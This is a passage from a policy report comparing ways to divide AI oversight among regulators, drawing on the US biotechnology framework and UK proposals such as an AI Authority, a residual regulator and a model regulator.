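In both cases the product changed long before any regulator finished an investigation. Publicity and the threat of losing a market seem to have been the main reasons. The Italian authority acted faster than Ofcom mainly because it could issue a binding order before completing its investigation. Coordination cannot explain the difference, since Ofcom and the ICO coordinated at least as closely as the European authorities had when Italy acted.

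### Why banks and power networks are different

These cases became regulatory emergencies because the harm was easy to see. Anyone could look at the pictures on X, and ChatGPT's users noticed strangers' conversation titles on their own screens. But an unwanted loan application shows up only in one customer's credit record, and an unaffordable repayment plan looks like any other. Regulators that respond quickly to a scandal might never learn of a fault whose harm is spread across many firms. Two widely noticed cases are no evidence of how many such faults exist.

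OpenAI and xAI had also built both the model and the product, so regulators knew whom to write to, and each company could change its service in days. But a correction to the model behind a bank's assistant may have to pass through several firms.

Switching off the product is also riskier in these industries. Italians could manage without ChatGPT for four weeks, but suddenly stopping an AI system that detects payment fraud or balances supply and demand on a power network could cause more harm than the fault that worried the regulator. The bank or network operator would need a tested replacement before the regulator gave the order, which was not necessary in either chatbot case.

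Sector regulators have an advantage that Ofcom lacked with standalone Grok. The bank and the network operator hold licences, so their regulators can require fallback plans in advance and order a change without first deciding whether the AI counts as a search engine. Neither chatbot case tested whether one sector's regulator would know that another industry had the same fault, or whether the two regulators could persuade a developer outside both industries to fix it.

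## Which arrangements have been proposed for AI, and which gaps would they close?

American regulators faced a similar problem with genetic engineering in the 1980s. The same techniques could produce a food crop, a medicine, a pesticide or a microbe that cleans up waste, and different agencies already regulated those products under laws older than the technology. The government responded with a policy that assigned each kind of product to an agency. This policy is the nearest precedent for dividing the oversight of AI among agencies.

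### Biotechnology since 1986

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) explained how agencies would apply existing laws to biotechnology, and it created no new ones. The office argued that existing laws could protect the public sooner than new ones, and that a single statute was impractical because biotechnology products had so many uses.

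The framework sought to make one agency responsible for each use of a product where possible. When several agencies had a role, it named a lead agency and called for joint or coordinated reviews. The table lists some of the original assignments. APHIS is the Department of Agriculture's plant and animal health service.

| Product | Lead or sole agency | Also involved |
|---|---|---|
| Food and food additives | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Agriculture Department inspectors, for meat and poultry |
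| Human drugs and medical devices | FDA | None |
| Plants and animals | APHIS | FDA and food inspectors, for food uses |
| Microbial pesticides released outdoors | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | APHIS, if the microbe might harm plants or animals |

The Reagan administration expected this to reduce concern about overlapping reviews, according to a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1986). The agencies also agreed to include one another's scientists in reviews, and a committee of senior officials was responsible for keeping their definitions and standards consistent.

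*A call for congressional action* (2025) recounts that the committee had stopped working by 1989. The EPA had proposed rules for engineered microbes, and other agencies on the committee asked the White House budget office to block the rules. The committee could not settle the dispute because no statute gave it the authority.

The framework has worked well for some products and badly for others. Rainbow papaya, engineered to resist a virus that was ruining Hawaiian farms, went through three agencies in about two years. A mosquito engineered to have only non-biting male offspring still had no US approval after 15 years. Its developer applied to the Department of Agriculture in 2010, the FDA took over in 2011, and the EPA later replaced the FDA. *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026), by NSCEB, a commission Congress set up on biotechnology and national security, attributes the delay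 to these transfers.

The transfers are probably only part of the explanation, since the FDA alone spent about five years on its environmental assessment. But the papaya fitted the 1986 categories because it was a plant that people eat, whereas an insect released to reduce disease could count as an animal with a drug in it or as a pesticide, and the agencies took years to decide which.

The White House updated the framework in 1992 and 2017 but made few changes to which agency does what. According to the White House, the group that prepared the 2017 update had instructions to clarify which agency was responsible for which products. *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017), a review by the National Academies, America's main scientific advisory body, found the framework flexible but identified possible gaps in jurisdiction. Even where an agency had jurisdiction, the law might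 require it to prove a product unsafe before acting, and almost none of the statutes gave agencies adequate powers to monitor products after sale. The review also raised doubts about whether the agencies had enough staff, and it recommended a single point of entry to direct each product to the right agency.

Assigning a lead agency to each use works better for a genetically engineered papaya than for an AI model. Under such a rule, a financial regulator would lead on the bank's credit assistant and an energy regulator on the repayment agent, but no agency would lead on the model behind both. One of the reforms that NSCEB suggests would come closer to suiting AI. Agencies would review a widely used microbe once, separately from the traits that each company adds to it. This is roughly the distinction between a model and its uses, although models, unlike microbes, get new versions every few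 months.

NSCEB also wants Congress to create a coordination office in the White House and to require agencies to sign agreements that name a lead, set deadlines and establish how to resolve disagreements. *A call for congressional action*, which has a contributor from the biotechnology company Novonesis, supports the office and argues that it needs clear statutory authority. The fate of the 1980s committee is good evidence that it needs such authority.

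### Four ways for oversight to fail

Proposals for AI range from a coordinator with few powers to a regulator that could sanction developers. Four versions of the running example help to compare them:

- The model treats questions as instructions in every sector where firms use it.
- A shop's recruitment assistant runs on the same model. An applicant asks whether she could withdraw later if she needed to, and the assistant withdraws her application. No specialist regulator oversees the shop's hiring.
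- The financial, energy and communications regulators each receive twenty complaints, and each assumes that another will contact the developer.
- The developer closes its public chatbot, moves its headquarters and sells only the model.

Uses of AI without a regulator are fairly common. Besides recruitment, benefits and tax, the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 report *Regulating AI in the UK* pointed to unevenly regulated public services, such as policing and education, and to ordinary businesses such as shops. Regulated industries have gaps too. The FCA examines how a bank treats its borrowers, but no regulator routinely inspects how the same bank's software sorts job applications.

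### Lord Holmes's AI Authority

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill in November 2023 to create an AI Authority. Under the text published by UK Parliament, the Authority would ensure that existing regulators take account of AI and align their approaches. *UK House of Lords introduce bill setting the stage for AI regulation* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023) lists further functions, including analysing gaps in regulators' responsibilities and reviewing whether product safety, privacy and consumer law is adequate for AI.

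The gap analysis would have to begin with a list of regulators and what they regulate. Holmes points out that the government's white paper refers repeatedly to regulators but contains no such list.

An authority like this could notice that three regulators had complaints about the same model and tell them. But its listed functions do not include ordering a developer to repair a model or ordering a regulator to open a case. "Ensure" is a strong word, but much of what the Authority could do would depend on the detailed regulations that ministers made. Ministers could also amend its functions or dissolve it without a new Act of Parliament, after consulting whomever they thought appropriate. This would let them add a missing power quickly, but it would also let them dissolve an authority that embarrassed the government.

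The public would pay the scheme's running cost, and the bill would also require businesses to appoint officers responsible for AI at their own expense. Small firms that only use a chatbot might notice this requirement more than any other part of the scheme.

The bill reached its third reading in the Lords on 10 May 2024, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, but did not become law. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) records only a first reading. In February, Holmes (2026) was still calling for a law covering all sectors.

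### Shared specialists, or a duty on each regulator

A cheaper idea is to give regulators a shared pool of technical staff. In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, proposed a hub where regulators could share expertise on AI. In 2014 the law professor Ryan Calo had proposed a similar body for the US, a federal robotics commission that would mainly advise other agencies.

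Sharing specialists saves money because no regulator needs a full team all the time. At a hypothetical £100,000 a year each, 60 shared specialists would cost £6 million. If 13 regulators each hired five, they would spend £6.5 million, and none of them would have enough people for a difficult case.

The unit would have no power over anyone, but it might still help counter the assumption that somebody else is dealing with a problem. The same engineers would answer questions from the energy and financial regulators, so they could notice when the same fault appeared in both sectors and, if confidentiality rules allowed, say so.

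One proposal is to make each regulator responsible for considering AI. When the UK government published its five AI principles in 2023, it expected to add a legal duty on regulators to have due regard to them. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended this duty, but the government has not introduced it. Under such a duty, Ofgem would have to consider whether an energy supplier's AI agent was fair and whether customers could challenge its decisions.

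But sector regulators can consider a principle without acting on it, as their duty to consider competition law first has shown. A duty to consider AI could easily produce no more than a paragraph in each annual report. It would be stronger if regulators had to publish their reasons for not acting on a known fault. Even then, it would give Ofgem no power over the developer, and it would not cover recruitment, which has no regulator.

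### A regulator for whatever is left

A residual regulator would cover every use of AI that no sector regulator covers. It is the only proposal that directly addresses the case of the applicant who lost her chance of a job. The regulator could also oversee AI used in benefits decisions and in shops, so its workload would be hard to predict.

The main difficulty would be defining what the residual regulator covers. If it covers only what others do not, each new product could start an argument about whether anyone else covers it, as the engineered mosquito did. A default with a deadline could help here too. The residual regulator would handle every disputed case unless a sector regulator accepted it within 30 days. Without such a rule, the new body would be one more authority that others could leave problems to.

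The nearest current proposal, from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, is much broader. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), MPs and peers call for a single independent statutory body that would be the central contact for concerns about AI, monitor harms, set codes of practice and penalise providers that broke the rules. The committee also wants legal duties on companies at every stage of the supply chain, bans on some uses and prior approval for some high-risk ones.

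Prior approval would cover both the shop and the developer, but it would be expensive because it means examining products before anyone has complained about them. The government's reply was due on 14 November and had not appeared by 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

### One regulator for models, many for uses

Under the last proposal, one regulator would oversee models, and sector regulators would oversee what firms do with them. The AI Office already has this role for models in the EU, though it also supervises many finished systems. In 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. They also suggested considering concurrent enforcement powers for state attorneys general, who could then serve as a backup to that body.

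In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to close gaps including the lack of legal powers to access models and of independent checks on developers' safety claims. Britain could build a regulator for AI models on the AI Security Institute, which already tests models with developers' consent. This would save time, but developers may be less open with testers who can fine them.

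In the running example, a case might go like this:

1. The sector regulators report complaints to the model regulator, along with the name and version of the model.
2. The model regulator puts the same customer questions to the original model and to each firm's product.
3. If the original model has the fault, the regulator orders the developer to correct it and to warn every firm that uses it. If only the bank's version has the fault, the case goes back to the financial regulator.
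4. The sector regulators check that the correction has worked in each product.

The second step could be the hardest. Wang and colleagues argue that once a firm has fine-tuned a model and built it into an application, nobody can cleanly separate the result into its original parts. They also doubt that testing a model on its own can reveal much about harm, because harm depends so much on the people and procedures around the model. A model regulator would therefore need evidence from the sector regulators as well as its own tests.

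Wang and colleagues would allow rules based on a model's technical features only if rules about uses are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. The fault in the example might not be severe enough, since a single unwanted loan application is not a catastrophe. However, a power to order the repair of a proven fault does not require a rule about size or computing power, and it could apply to any model that causes the same harm in several places.

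The definition of a model would also matter because developers could design around it. European law on genetically modified crops covered particular techniques, and seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which also produced genetic changes. Wang and colleagues use this as a warning about rules tied to a technology. A developer might likewise design a model to stay just below a computing threshold, which could be cheaper than moving its headquarters.

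### How the proposals compare

The table shows whether each proposal, as its supporters describe it, would end each of the four failures. It also covers the biotechnology framework's rule that each use has a lead agency. "Partly" means the arrangement would make the failure less likely or easier to discover, but might not end it.

| Arrangement | Defect in every sector | Use that nobody covers | Case left to another regulator | Developer that restructures |
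|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency for each use | No: the model itself has no lead | No: an unlisted use has no agency | Partly: each product has a named lead, but the shared fault does not | No: nobody leads on a bare model |
| Coordinating authority | Partly: it can spot the pattern but has no clear power to order a repair | Partly: it can identify the gap, and Parliament has to fill it | Partly: it can press regulators to act | No: it would not supervise the developer directly |
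| Central technical unit | Partly: it can find the cause | No: it serves existing regulators | Partly: the same staff may see both cases | No: it has no powers |
| Duty to consider AI principles | No: each regulator considers its own sector | No: no regulator has the duty | Partly: a regulator may have to explain its inaction | No: the duty is not on the developer |
| Residual regulator | No: it covers only the remaining uses | Yes: this is its purpose | Partly: only if disputed cases go to it by default | Partly: it gains products that leave a regulated sector, but not a bare model |
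| Joint Committee's single AI body | Yes, if its sanctions include ordering a repair | Yes: its remit is not limited by sector | Partly: it collects complaints, but others may still wait for it | Mostly: duties apply throughout the supply chain |
| Model regulator with sector regulators | Yes, if it can order a repair and hears about complaints | No: it can correct the model but not supervise the shop's hiring | Partly: someone is responsible for the model, but disputes about uses remain | Mostly: selling only the model does not remove it from oversight |

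"Mostly" appears in the last column because a developer abroad may ignore an order. Smith reports that the British government has proposed powers to inspect AI companies wherever they are. These would help a regulator obtain evidence, but to enforce a repair, the regulator would probably have to threaten the developer's British sales.

A model regulator and a residual regulator would together close most of the gaps in the table, but none of the proposals works well if each regulator keeps its twenty complaints to itself. A duty to report faults and name the model involved would help, and would cost much less than a new regulator. Cybersecurity already has a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, where anyone who uses a faulty program can learn about the fault. With a similar catalogue of model faults, the shop and the energy supplier could learn of a fault at the same time.

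### Expertise, duplication and a regulator that is too close or too busy

Wang and colleagues object that a single framework for AI would push aside the people who understand each problem. Copyright lawyers and weapons inspectors have different methods, and a rule that suits one field may do harm in another. This is a strong argument against moving all AI oversight into one body, but a weaker one against a regulator that deals only with models, because Ofgem, for example, would still decide what an affordable repayment plan is.

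Firms worry more about answering the same questions several times. In biotechnology, according to NSCEB, agencies often ask for the same data and rarely share it. The commission suggests a single application form with extra sections for each type of product, and a requirement that agencies share what companies submit. AI regulators could similarly collect a developer's test results once and share them, but the law would have to let them use the results for more than one purpose. The EU's rules for the AI Office largely prevent this.

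A central model regulator might also become too close to the companies it oversees, because it would deal mainly with a few very rich developers and would want to hire the same engineers as they do. Sector regulators offer some protection because they hear from businesses that use the models, such as banks and energy suppliers, which will complain if the model regulator is ignoring a fault that drives away their customers. This protection depends on sector regulators keeping their own powers to act if the model regulator does nothing.

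Overload may be the more immediate danger for a new AI regulator. The National Academies doubted that three large, established agencies had enough staff for the coming biotechnology products, and the AI regulator would start with far fewer people. To keep its workload manageable, it could begin with faults that at least two sectors had reported, plus any single case of serious harm. A less serious fault confined to one industry would then have to wait, even if that industry's regulator could not get the developer to fix it.
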